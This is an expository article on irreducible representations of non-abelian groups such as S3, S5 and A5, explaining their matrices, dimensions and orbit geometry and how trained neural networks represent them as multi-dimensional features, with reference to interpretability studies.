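# Higher-dimensional irreducible representations of non-abelian groups as features in neural networks

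## What is an irreducible representation, and which groups have large ones?

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one with no smaller representation inside it. If the order of combining elements never matters, as when adding hours on a clock, the irreps are small. Each element becomes a single complex number or, using only real numbers, usually a rotation of a plane. Groups in which order matters can have larger irreps. For example, the group of shuffles of five objects has irreps of four, five and six dimensions. F. G. Frobenius created the theory in 1896, according to *Introduction to representation theory* (Etingof, Golberg and colleagues, 2009). In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small neural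 networks to multiply the elements of several groups and described what the networks learned in terms of irreps.

### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members to give a member of the set. The rule must be associative, so (ab)c always equals a(bc). One member, the identity e, leaves every member unchanged when combined with it, and each member g has an inverse g⁻¹ that combines with g to give e. The hours on a clock form a group of twelve under addition, where 9 + 5 = 2. The identity is 0 (the clock's 12), and the inverse of 5 is 7. Groups like this, in which counting starts again after n steps, are called cyclic.

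The six permutations of three objects form the group S3. In this group, (12) is the swap of objects 1 and 2, and (123) is the cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Products run from right to left, so (12)(123) means the cycle followed by the swap. This gives (23), whereas (123)(12) gives (13). Because the order matters, S3 is non-abelian. The clock, where a + b = b + a for every pair, is abelian. S5, the group of permutations of five objects, is also non-abelian and has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members.

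A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group. On the clock, {0, 3, 6, 9} is a subgroup. Adding 1 to each member gives {1, 4, 7, 10}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5, 8, 11}. These three sets are the subgroup's cosets, and they divide the clock into equal parts. In S5, the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup, a copy of S4. Multiplying all 24 on the left by a fixed permutation σ gives every permutation that sends object 5 to the place where σ sends it. Object 5 can go to five places, so there are five cosets of 24 permutations each. Multiplying on the right gives a different division, based on which object ends up in place 5. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) base their account of trained networks on cosets like these.

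For some subgroups, the left and right cosets coincide. The important case in S5 is A5, the subgroup of 60 even permutations, meaning those produced by an even number of swaps. Its only other coset is the set of 60 odd permutations.

### Six matrices for a triangle

Formally, a representation assigns to each element g an invertible d by d matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h) for all g and h. The number d is its dimension. (Machine-learning papers also use the word "representation" for a network's internal activations, which is an unrelated sense.)

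The obvious representation of S3 shuffles the three entries of a vector (x, y, z). This three-dimensional representation splits into a line and a plane. Shuffling doesn't change a vector whose entries are all equal, so it fixes the line through (1, 1, 1). It also keeps the sum of the entries the same, so it maps the plane x + y + z = 0 into itself. A subspace is invariant if every matrix of the representation maps it into itself, and an irrep is a representation whose only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. Singh (2010), in *Representation Theory of Finite Groups*, splits the representation for any number n of objects the same way, into a line and an irreducible piece of dimension n − 1. For S5 that piece is four-dimensional and is called the standard representation.

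For S3 the piece is a plane. If we draw an equilateral triangle in this plane with corners 1, 2 and 3 at angles of 120, 240 and 0 degrees, every permutation of the corners is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle.

| Permutation | Motion of the triangle | First row of matrix | Second row of matrix | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | none | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| (123) | rotation by 120° | −1/2, −√3/2 | √3/2, −1/2 | −1 |
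| (132) | rotation by 240° | −1/2, √3/2 | −√3/2, −1/2 | −1 |
| (12) | reflection fixing corner 3 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 |
| (13) | reflection fixing corner 2 | −1/2, √3/2 | √3/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| (23) | reflection fixing corner 1 | −1/2, −√3/2 | −√3/2, 1/2 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix of (12) by the matrix of (123) flips the sign of the second row of the latter, which gives the matrix of (23). Multiplying them in the opposite order flips the sign of the second column instead, which gives the matrix of (13). Both results match the products of the permutations, so the matrices fail to commute in exactly the way the permutations do.

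Etingof and colleagues give a short proof that this two-dimensional representation is irreducible. A smaller nonzero invariant subspace would have to be a line that every matrix maps to itself. The matrix of (12) preserves only the horizontal and vertical axes, and a rotation by 120° moves both. The representation is also irreducible over the complex numbers, because the only complex lines the rotation preserves are those through (1, i) and (1, −i), which are not the axes.

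The last column of the table gives the character of the irrep, which is the trace of ρ(g) (the sum of its diagonal entries) as a function of g. Choosing different axes for the plane changes the individual matrix entries but not the trace. The trace is also the same for g and hgh⁻¹, for any h. Elements related in this way form a conjugacy class, and for permutations a class consists of all those with the same cycle lengths. The character is largest at the identity, where it equals d. Over the complex numbers, the character determines a representation up to the choice of axes, so mathematicians usually identify irreps by a table of traces without writing out the matrices.

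### Circles and tori from abelian groups

In an abelian group all the matrices ρ(g) commute, and commuting matrices share eigenvectors. The argument is short. Over the complex numbers every matrix ρ(g) has some eigenvalue λ. Take all vectors v with ρ(g)v = λv. For any other element h,

ρ(g)ρ(h)v = ρ(h)ρ(g)v = λρ(h)v,

so ρ(h)v belongs to the same set, and the set is an invariant subspace. If ρ is irreducible, the subspace has to be the whole space, and ρ(g) does nothing except multiply by λ. The same goes for every g. But then every line is invariant, and an irrep can afford this only if it is itself a line. Every complex irrep of an abelian group therefore has dimension one.

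A clock with n hours has n irreducible representations (irreps), one for each frequency k from 0 to n − 1. The irrep with frequency k sends hour m to the complex number exp(2πikm/n).

Network weights, however, are real numbers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that a real-valued function containing frequency k must contain its complex conjugate, frequency n − k, to the same degree. Together, the two frequencies span the same functions as cos(2πkm/n) and sin(2πkm/n). Plotting the cosine against the sine places the hours on a circle. Over the real numbers, the pair forms a single two-dimensional irrep in which hour m acts as a rotation by 2πkm/n. Networks that learn modular addition arrange numbers on circles of this kind.

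A twelve-hour clock has five such planes, for k = 1 to 5. With k = 1, the hours form the ordinary clock face. With k = 5, each hour advances by 150°, which reaches the same twelve points in a different order. With k = 3, the hours land on only four points, so hours 0, 4 and 8 coincide. The frequencies k = 0 and k = 6 have no partner because they are already real. The first sends every hour to 1, and the second sends even hours to +1 and odd hours to −1.

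Every finite abelian group is a product of cyclic groups, which can be pictured as clocks. For the product of a twelve-hour clock and a seven-day week, an irrep picks one frequency for each factor and multiplies the two resulting complex numbers. This gives a single complex number, so each irrep produces at most one circle. A torus appears when a system keeps two circles, one for the hour and one for the weekday. The pair of angles is then a point on a torus in four real dimensions, which split into two independent planes. Whether a circle or a torus appears can depend on which irreps are used rather than on the group. The product of a three-hour clock and a five-hour clock, which He and colleagues use as a running example, is the same group as a fifteen-hour clock. A product of two-hour clocks (the bitwise XOR operation) has only irreps with values +1 and −1, so it gives no circles.

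### Why non-abelian groups need matrices

By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group over the real or complex numbers splits into a direct sum of irreps. In a suitable basis, all its matrices have the same pattern of blocks along the diagonal, one for each irrep in the sum, and zeros elsewhere. The proof takes any projection onto an invariant subspace and averages it over the group. The averaged projection commutes with every ρ(g), so its kernel is also an invariant subspace, complementary to the first.

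A group of n elements can permute n basis vectors, one for each element, by left multiplication. Each element permutes them differently, so each has a different matrix. If all the group's complex irreps had dimension one, a single change of basis would make all these matrices diagonal. Diagonal matrices commute, so the group would be abelian. Every finite non-abelian group therefore has at least one complex irrep of dimension two or more.

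A one-dimensional irrep assigns a number to each group element. Because numbers commute, it sends every product of the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹ to 1. The number of one-dimensional irreps equals the size of the group divided by the size of the subgroup that these products generate, a result Singh sets as an exercise. In the symmetric groups, that subgroup consists of the even permutations. S5 has 120 elements, 60 of them even, so it has exactly two one-dimensional irreps: the trivial representation, which sends everything to 1, and the sign representation, which sends even permutations to +1 and odd ones to −1.

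A non-abelian group can still have only small irreps. The symmetries of a regular polygon with m sides form the dihedral group, which has m rotations and m reflections and is non-abelian when m is at least three. In any irrep of this group, let v be an eigenvector of the basic rotation and let w be its image under one reflection. Reflecting reverses the direction of rotation, so w is also an eigenvector, with the inverse eigenvalue. The rotations and the reflection all map the span of v and w into itself, so this span is the whole irrep, and its dimension is at most two. In the two-dimensional irreps, the group's rotations act as rotations of a plane, as they do for the cyclic group, and its reflections act as reflections of that plane.

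The same argument shows that, for every group, an irrep's dimension is at most the number of cosets of any abelian subgroup. Dihedral groups have small irreps because their rotations commute with each other and make up half the group, so the dimension is at most 2. In S5, the largest abelian subgroups have only six elements, so the bound is 20, which is too weak to be useful.

### Counting dimensions

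The dimensions obey one strict rule. If d₁, d₂, and so on are the dimensions of all the complex irreps of a group G, then

d₁² + d₂² + … = the number of elements of G.

A second rule is that the number of terms equals the number of conjugacy classes in the group. Together, the two rules often determine the whole list of dimensions.

S4 has five conjugacy classes, since a permutation of four objects has five possible patterns of cycle lengths. Two irreps have dimension one. The squares of the other three dimensions must add up to 22, and the only possibility is 4 + 9 + 9. S5 has seven classes, and again two irreps are one-dimensional. The standard representation has dimension four, and multiplying each of its matrices by the sign of the permutation gives another four-dimensional irrep. The trace of a permutation in the standard representation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus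 one, so a swap has trace 2 in the standard representation and −2 in the other, which shows that the two are different. The squares of these four dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 = 34 of the required 120. The remaining 86 must be a sum of three squares larger than 1, and the only possibility is 25 + 25 + 36.

| Group | Elements | Dimensions of the complex irreps | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
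| Twelve-hour clock | 12 | 1, twelve times | 12 |
| S3 | 6 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| Symmetries of a regular 59-gon | 118 | 1, 1, and 2 twenty-nine times | 2 + 29 × 4 = 118 |
| A4 | 12 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| S4 | 24 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2 + 4 + 18 = 24 |
| A5 | 60 | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1 + 18 + 16 + 25 = 60 |
| S5 | 120 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 2 + 32 + 50 + 36 = 120 |

A4, the group of even permutations of four objects, is the smallest group with a three-dimensional irrep. The squares of the dimensions of a group's irreps add up to the size of the group. A three-dimensional irrep contributes nine to this sum and the trivial representation contributes one, so the group must have at least ten elements. The dimension of an irrep must also divide the size of the group, which raises the minimum to twelve, the size of A4.

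The irreps of A5 follow from those of S5. A5 contains only the even permutations, whose sign is +1, so an irrep of S5 and its sign-flipped partner become the same on A5. The two one-dimensional irreps therefore merge, as do the two four-dimensional and the two five-dimensional ones. The six-dimensional irrep splits into two different three-dimensional ones, as Chughtai and colleagues note. One of these represents A5 as the rotations of a regular icosahedron.

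### Splitting functions on a group into blocks

A function on S5 is a list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation. A network that multiplies permutations contains many such lists. For example, the weights from the 120 possible inputs to a single neuron form one, so He and colleagues treat each weight vector as a function on the group.

An irrep of dimension d supplies d² functions on the group, because each entry of its matrix is a number that varies with g. The space they span is the irrep's matrix-entry block. Matrix entries from different irreps are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over the group. Entries from different positions in the same irrep are also orthogonal, in coordinates where the matrices preserve lengths. Etingof and colleagues prove both results and show that all the entries together form a basis for the functions on the group. Counting the functions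 in that basis gives the sum-of-squares rule.

For S3, the top-left entries in the table of triangle matrices, read downwards, are 1, −1/2, −1/2, 1, −1/2, −1/2. They sum to zero, so this function is orthogonal to the constant function. The sum is still zero after changing the sign of the last three entries, which belong to the odd permutations, so the function is also orthogonal to the sign. The mean of the squares is 1/2, which matches the general formula 1/d. The constant, the sign and the four matrix entries make six functions, as many as the group has elements.

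For S5 the blocks have sizes 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36. A block of size d² contains d copies of the irrep, one for each column of the matrix, so the 16-dimensional block of the standard representation holds four copies of a four-dimensional space. Changing coordinates mixes the entries within a block but leaves the block unchanged, so the block is determined by the group, while individual entries depend on the choice of coordinates. Chughtai and colleagues call each block a "representation space" and measure how much of a network's weights lies in each one.

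The group Fourier transform is the procedure that carries out this splitting. For each irrep ρ it computes a d by d matrix of coefficients from a function f,

F(ρ) = average over g of f(g)ρ(g⁻¹),

and one recovers f by adding up, over all irreps, d times the trace of F(ρ)ρ(g). On a clock every ρ is a single complex number and this is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, with one coefficient per frequency. On a non-abelian group some coefficients are matrices. Stander and colleagues concede that such coefficients look harder to interpret than the original function, and they make use of them by keeping the contribution of each irrep as a separate function on the group.

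Some functions on S3 can be written using only a constant and one matrix entry. For example, let f be 1 on the permutations that leave object 3 in place, which are e and (12), and 0 on the other four. Then f equals 1/3 plus 2/3 of the top-left matrix entry. Corner 3 of the triangle sits at the point (1, 0), so the top-left entry is the horizontal coordinate of the point where corner 3 ends up, which is 1 if the corner stays and −1/2 if it moves. The function f, which indicates whether a permutation belongs to the subgroup {e, (12)}, is therefore a linear function of that point's position in the plane.

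### Irreps over the real numbers

Network weights are real, so complex irreps sometimes have to be converted to real ones, and the result depends on their type. An irrep of real type can be written with real matrices of the same size. An irrep of complex type differs from its complex conjugate, and the two combine into one real irrep of twice the dimension, which is how the clock's circles arise. An irrep of quaternionic type is equivalent to its conjugate but has no real version of the same size, so its dimension also doubles. The smallest example is the two-dimensional irrep of the eight-element group formed by the quaternion units ±1, ±i, ±j, ±k, which becomes four-dimensional over the real numbers. The average of χ(g²) over the group, where χ is the character of the complex irrep, is 1 for real type, 0 for complex type and −1 for quaternionic type. The sum-of-squares rule holds for complex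 irreps but can fail for real ones. Full permutation groups such as S5 avoid these complications because all their irreps can be written with rational entries, as Stander and colleagues observe. When every irrep is of real type, the dimensions themselves (without squaring) add up to the number of elements that are their own inverse. In S5 the dimensions sum to 26, which matches the identity, 10 single swaps and 15 double swaps.

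### Features and sparse autoencoders

For each input, a layer of a neural network outputs a list of real numbers, which is a point in that layer's activation space. In interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, a feature is usually a property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in this space. The further the activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. In a broader usage, a feature can fill a subspace of several dimensions. The hour on a clock face is an example, because reading it requires both coordinates of the plane. The term has no settled definition. Chughtai and colleagues, who treat irreps as the features of their networks, remark in a footnote that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give.

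A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to find such directions. Given an activation vector x, it computes a list of coefficients

f = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

with a learned offset c and learned vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. These vectors are the atoms of the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than x has entries. Training minimises the loss

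‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for that sparsity. The atoms must have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest coefficients for each input. In the standard design, each atom is a single direction with its own non-negative coefficient, and the penalty adds up the individual coefficients, with no term for groups of atoms that span a subspace together.

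## What shape does such a feature have?

How well single directions can describe an irrep depends on where the activations lie inside its subspace. Three easily confused numbers matter here. The first is the irrep's dimension d, which is the number of coordinates in the vectors its matrices act on. The second is the dimension of the matrix-entry block, which is d² because the block contains every entry of the matrix. The third is the number of distinct points the inputs occupy, which the irrep alone doesn't determine. For the standard representation of S5, d is 4 and d² is 16, but the 120 permutations can occupy as few as five points or as many as 120.

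### Five points in four dimensions

Let e₁ to e₅ be the basis vectors of five-dimensional space. A permutation σ sends eᵢ to the basis vector with index σ(i). The standard representation acts on the vectors whose entries sum to zero, and subtracting 1/5 from every entry of a basis vector projects it into that space. For e₅ the result is

p₅ = (−1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, 4/5).

Each of the five projected vectors has squared length 4/5, and any two of them have inner product −1/5. After rescaling to length one, the inner product is −1/4, an angle of about 104.5°. The five points are all equally far from one another, which is impossible in three dimensions. They are the corners of a regular simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. For n objects, the inner product of any two rescaled vectors is −1/(n − 1).

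A permutation moves the projected vectors as it moves the basis vectors, because it fixes the subtracted vector. The swap (12) exchanges p₁ and p₂ and fixes the other three, so it acts as a reflection. A cycle through all five objects moves all five projected vectors.

The orbit of a vector is the set of points that the group's matrices send it to. Applying all 120 permutations to p₅ gives only five points. The 24 permutations that keep object 5 in place form the stabiliser of p₅, the subgroup that leaves the vector fixed. An orbit has one point for each left coset of the stabiliser, which here gives 120/24 = 5. The point that a permutation sends p₅ to depends only on where object 5 goes, not on the order of the other four.

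Other vectors in the same space have larger orbits. The vector p₁ + p₂ has ten positions, one for each pair of objects. A vector with five different entries, such as (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), has 120. The possible sizes are 5, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120, depending on which entries of the starting vector are equal. *Orbitopes* (Sanyal, Sottile and Sturmfels, 2009) defines an orbitope as the convex hull of an orbit, the smallest convex set that contains it. For a finite group, the hull is a polytope. If the matrices preserve lengths, every point of the orbit is a corner of this polytope, because all the points are equally far from the origin.

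The same five points can come from an abelian group. In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) study addition on a clock with p hours, where p is prime, and show that a solution using every frequency places the hours at the corners of a regular simplex, with cosine −1/(p − 1) between any two. For five hours this is −1/4, as above. The clock's rotations split the four-dimensional space into two invariant planes, one for each frequency. S5 permutes the points in many more ways, and no plane is invariant under all of them.

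### The whole matrix as a point

A layer can also hold the entire matrix of the irrep. The standard representation of S₅ assigns a different 4×4 matrix to each of the 120 permutations, so the feature is a set of 120 points in 16 dimensions.

The arrangement is easiest to see in the 5 by 5 permutation matrices, where column j has a single 1, in row σ(j). In suitable coordinates, each one splits into the 4 by 4 standard matrix and a 1 for the line of constant vectors. That 1 is the same for every permutation, so the 120 permutation matrices and the 120 standard matrices, viewed as points, form the same shape.

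Any weighted average of permutation matrices is doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to one. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that every doubly stochastic matrix is such an average, and that the doubly stochastic matrices form a polytope whose corners are the permutation matrices. The conditions on rows and columns leave (5 − 1)² = 16 of the 25 entries free, which matches the size of the block.

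Each point inside the polytope is an average of the permutation matrices, weighted by a probability for each permutation. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that object j goes to place i. Many distributions give the same interior point, because a full distribution has 119 free parameters and the average has only 16.

The inner product of two standard matrices ρ(g) and ρ(h) is the number of objects that g and h send to the same place, minus one. Dividing by 4 gives the cosine of the angle between them.

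| Objects that g and h send to the same place | Cosine | Number of such h for a given g |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 0 | −1/4 | 44 |

The nearest neighbours of a permutation are the ten that differ from it by one swap. Keeping only column 5 of each permutation matrix projects this larger shape onto the five-point simplex, sending 24 of the 120 points to each vertex. Each of the other columns also gives such a projection. The five columns sum to a constant vector, so four of them determine the fifth, which matches the four copies of the irrep in the block.

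### Tetrahedra, icosahedra and dodecahedra in networks

Point sets like these appear in trained weights. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to multiply group elements. They define a ρ-set as a set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute among themselves. The simplest ρ-set is a single orbit, and every finite ρ-set is a union of orbits.

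To find these sets, Wu and colleagues treated a neuron's weights for the left input as a function of the group element x and fitted them with the matrix entries of one irrep ρ. For irreps of real type, the fitted weight was, up to scale, b · ρ(x)a for two vectors a and b. In the networks that matched their account, all neurons using the same irrep shared nearly the same a, while their b vectors fell into tight clusters. They then checked that every ρ(x) sent the centre of each cluster close to another centre.

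In a network trained on S4, the centres formed a tetrahedron, the three-dimensional version of the simplex above. In a network trained on A5, they formed an icosahedron, which has 12 corners. A5 acts on three-dimensional space as the 60 rotations of the icosahedron. Five of these, including the identity, keep a given corner in place, so the orbit has 60/5 = 12 points. These are clean examples, but the researchers found by inspection that 48% of the S4 networks and 78% of the A5 networks departed from their full account, in which every pair of vectors in the set has its own neuron.

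The corners of these solids are directions that the weights pick out, but the inputs can occupy many more points. Input x contributes the vector ρ(x)a. For the five-point set of S5, the inner product of this vector with one member of the set is one entry of the list a after x has permuted it, so a single neuron's weight takes at most five values. If the five entries of a are all different, the neurons together distinguish all 120 inputs.

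Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found a related solid in activations. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state, to report the running product of elements of A5. Partway through training, the networks could narrow the answer to three candidates, which formed a coset of a three-element subgroup. Zhang and Li averaged the hidden states for each of the 20 such cosets. In four of six networks, the averages lay in three dimensions, close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Feeding in another element moved the averages almost exactly as a rotation would. For example, one five-cycle turned them by 72°.

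The shape follows from the stabiliser, which is the three-element subgroup. In a three-dimensional irrep of A5, this subgroup consists of rotations about one axis, so a point on that axis has an orbit of 60/3 = 20 points, the vertices of a dodecahedron. Starting from an axis of fivefold symmetry instead gives the icosahedron. In the other two networks, the averages needed seven dimensions, which split into a three-dimensional and a four-dimensional part. The dodecahedron describes only the averages, since individual hidden states varied within each coset and did not rotate rigidly. But the networks do use these subspaces. Zhang and Li replaced only the three- or seven-dimensional part of a hidden state with the same part from another sequence. Over the next 50 steps, between 90.0% and 99.9% of the predictions followed the other sequence's coset, as updated by the remaining inputs.

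### How small can a rho-set be?

The standard representation multiplied by the sign also has dimension four, but its smallest ρ-set is twice as large. In this irrep, an even permutation moves the five vectors as before, while an odd one also negates them. The swap (12), which fixes p₅ in the standard representation, sends it to −p₅ here. The orbit therefore contains all five vectors and their negatives. Only the 12 even permutations that keep object 5 in place fix p₅, which gives 120/12 = 10 points.

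Every nonzero starting vector has an orbit of at least ten points. A smaller orbit would need a stabiliser with more than 12 elements, and the only subgroups of S5 that large are the copies of S4, the groups of order 20, A5 and S5 itself. None of them fixes a nonzero vector in the sign-twisted irrep.

Wu and colleagues list the smallest ρ-sets for every irrep of S5 and use their sizes to explain why networks learn some irreps more often than others. The smallest ρ-set for the trivial representation has one point.

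| Irrep of S5 | Fewest points | Elements in stabiliser | What the points stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 60 | even or odd |
| Standard | 5 | 24 | the five objects |
| Standard times sign | 10 | 12 | the five objects, each with a plus or minus |
| First five-dimensional | 6 | 20 | the six subgroups of order five |
| Second five-dimensional | 10 | 12 | the ten pairs of objects |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 6 | the twenty ordered pairs of objects |

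Their table of minimum sizes lists 12 points for the second five-dimensional irrep, but the stabiliser listed beside it has 12 elements, which gives 120/12 = 10 points.

The two five-dimensional irreps have quite different geometry. In the first, the six points form a regular simplex, with cosine −1/5 between any two. In the second, each of the ten points corresponds to a pair of objects, and the cosine between two points is 1/3 if their pairs have no object in common and −1/3 if they share one. The second irrep is the first multiplied by the sign of the permutation, so the six simplex points and their negatives would also work for it, but that set has 12 points instead of ten.

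### Spheres and continuous rotations

Orbits of continuous groups can be curves or surfaces. For example, rotations in three dimensions can send a nonzero three-dimensional vector to any point at the same distance from the origin, so the vector's orbit is a sphere. Its stabiliser, the set of rotations that leave it unchanged, consists of the rotations about the vector's axis.

*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) explains that the group of 3D rotations, SO(3), has one irrep for each odd dimension 1, 3, 5 and so on. The irreps come from the spherical harmonics, functions on the sphere sorted by degree l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. There are 2l + 1 independent functions of degree l, and rotating any one of them gives a combination of functions of the same degree. The single function of degree 0 is constant. The three of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and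 z, so together they transform like an ordinary vector. Degree 2 corresponds to symmetric 3 by 3 matrices with trace zero, which have five free entries.

An orbit has at most three dimensions, even in a seven-dimensional irrep, because three angles specify a rotation. For example, the five-dimensional irrep can represent a direction r by the matrix rrᵀ − I/3, where I is the identity matrix. As r varies over the sphere, these matrices form a two-dimensional surface that spans all five dimensions. Opposite directions r and −r give the same matrix.

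A finite orbit has no such surface. The corners of the icosahedron lie on a sphere, but the group A5 never moves a corner to a point between them. Methods that estimate the dimension of a data set from distances between neighbours can therefore fail. Kam and colleagues examined a standard method that divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest, and infers the dimension from how this ratio varies. On a single finite orbit the ratio is the same at every point, because the group can carry any point to any other without changing distances, so the estimate is undefined. With added noise the estimate is defined but inversely proportional to the size of the noise, whereas a true torus gives a stable value near 2. On the learned embeddings of a network for addition modulo 47, the method returned 68, although the embeddings had only 64 coordinates.

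Counting the independent directions that the points span is more reliable for such features. This count is four for the five-point simplex and 16 for the 120 matrices.

### What a flat plot shows

A two-dimensional plot of the simplex depends on the chosen plane. A cycle through all five objects rotates one plane by 72°, and in that plane the five points form a regular pentagon, so the plot looks just like a five-hour clock. Some pairs of points appear 1.6 times as far apart as others, although all ten distances are equal in four dimensions. In the plane where only the first three entries vary, p₁, p₂ and p₃ form a triangle and the other two points coincide at its centre.

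The five points are spread equally in every direction of their four-dimensional space, so projecting them onto any plane keeps exactly half of their variance. For the 120 matrices in 16 dimensions, a plane keeps one eighth. Many points can also coincide in a projection. For example, plotting the two entries of the permutation matrix that record whether objects 4 and 5 stay in place puts all 120 permutations on four spots. Six permutations keep both objects in place, 18 keep only object 4, 18 keep only object 5, and 78 move both.

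Chughtai and colleagues trained a network on S5 and plotted the weights applied to the two inputs using t-SNE, which keeps nearby points together but distorts larger distances. The plots showed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. The subgroup varied from run to run, and because t-SNE is itself random, the researchers were unsure whether the pattern was meaningful.

They plotted the output weights using principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance. The plot showed two clusters, the even and the odd permutations. It did not reveal the standard representation, even though that accounted for 84.5% of the output weights and the sign for 9.6%. This is probably because the sign's share lies along a single direction, while the standard representation's share, if spread evenly over 16 directions, comes to only 5.3% for each.

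## In what sense can such a subspace not be split into one-dimensional features?

"Irreducible" has two meanings here. In group theory, a subspace is irreducible if it contains no smaller nonzero subspace that all the group's matrices map into itself. In interpretability, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no change of axes divides it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The group definition depends on how points move when another element multiplies them, while the statistical definition depends only on where the points lie and how often each occurs. The five-point feature of S5 is irreducible in the group sense but reducible in the statistical sense.

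Older research on "disentangled" encodings, which are meant to store separate facts about the world separately, makes the same distinction. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) contrasts a definition of disentangling based on statistically independent factors with one based on symmetry.

### No axis survives every permutation

Suppose a network kept only the coordinate along some axis v in the four-dimensional space of S5's standard representation. If multiplying by a permutation gave a new value that also depended on other coordinates, the network would have to keep those too. The coordinate can therefore work as a feature on its own only if every permutation at most rescales it, which requires every matrix in the representation to map the line through v to itself.

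No axis meets this condition. The five entries of v sum to zero and are not all zero, so at least two of them differ, say those for objects i and j. Swapping the two objects gives

ρ((i j))v = v − (vᵢ − vⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ).

The swap adds a multiple of eᵢ − eⱼ to v, which moves v off its line unless v already points along eᵢ − eⱼ. If it does, swapping i with a third object k turns v into a multiple of eₖ − eⱼ, which lies on a different line. For example, the swap (45) sends p₅ to p₄, so the new coordinate along p₅ equals the old coordinate along p₄. A network that had kept only the p₅ coordinate would not have that value.

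The same formula rules out invariant subspaces of dimension two or three. Any invariant subspace that contains v also contains the difference between v and its swapped version, so it contains eᵢ − eⱼ. Further permutations turn eᵢ − eⱼ into every other difference of two basis vectors, and those differences span all four dimensions.

Rotations of a plane commute, so a single choice of complex coordinates makes them all diagonal. *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (Cohen and Welling, 2014) uses this fact to explain why the Fourier transform reduces rotations of a circular signal to separate complex numbers. The four-dimensional representation of S5 has no such basis, because diagonal matrices commute and the matrices of (12) and (23) do not. Each matrix has its own eigenvectors, but these change from one permutation to the next. The matrix of (12) reverses e₁ − e₂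 and fixes every vector in the three dimensions orthogonal to it, while the matrix of a cycle through all five objects has four complex eigenvectors.

Irreducibility is a stronger condition than failing to commute. Two matrices that do not commute cannot share a full basis of eigenvectors, but they can share some eigenvectors. For example, the swaps (12) and (23) do not commute, yet both fix e₄ − e₅. In an irrep of dimension two or more, no vector is an eigenvector of every group element.

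Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, reach a similar conclusion about rotations in three dimensions. They call an encoding disentangled if it splits into subspaces, each of which changes under one factor of the symmetry group and ignores the others. Their example is an object that changes colour and moves around a grid with wrapped edges. Its horizontal position, vertical position and colour can each be encoded as a separate circle. The group of 3D rotations is not a product of rotations about the x, y and z axes, because turning an object by 90° about x and then about y gives a different result from the opposite order. A single subspace therefore has to represent all three. Many earlier measures of disentangling required one dimension per factor, but Higgins and colleagues drop this requirement.

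### Why principal components find no preferred axis

Principal component analysis cannot supply the missing axes because of Schur's lemma, which states that, for complex irreps, a linear map that commutes with every matrix of the irrep is a multiple of the identity. Etingof and colleagues prove the lemma with the same argument that shows abelian irreps are one-dimensional. Any eigenspace of the map is an invariant subspace, so it must be the whole space.

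Schur's lemma, which says that any linear map commuting with an irreducible representation is a multiple of the identity, can fail over the real numbers. A 90° rotation of the plane commutes with every other rotation but is not a multiple of the identity. The proof needs an eigenvalue, and this rotation has no real one. Covariance matrices avoid this problem because they are symmetric and so always have a real eigenvalue. *Exact distinguishability between real-valued and complex-valued Haar random quantum states* (2025) gives the corresponding result for density matrices, which play a similar role in quantum theory, over both real and complex spaces.

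To apply the lemma, let x = ρ(g)a, where a is a fixed vector, every g is equally likely and the matrices preserve lengths. Every matrix leaves the mean of x in place, and in an irrep of dimension two or more only the zero vector has this property. The covariance is therefore

C = average over g of ρ(g)aaᵀρ(g)ᵀ.

Multiplying C by ρ(h) on the left and ρ(h)ᵀ on the right replaces each g with hg, which only reorders the terms of the average. So ρ(h)C = Cρ(h) for every h, and C is a multiple of the identity. Each term has trace ‖a‖², which fixes the multiple:

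C = (‖a‖²/d) I.

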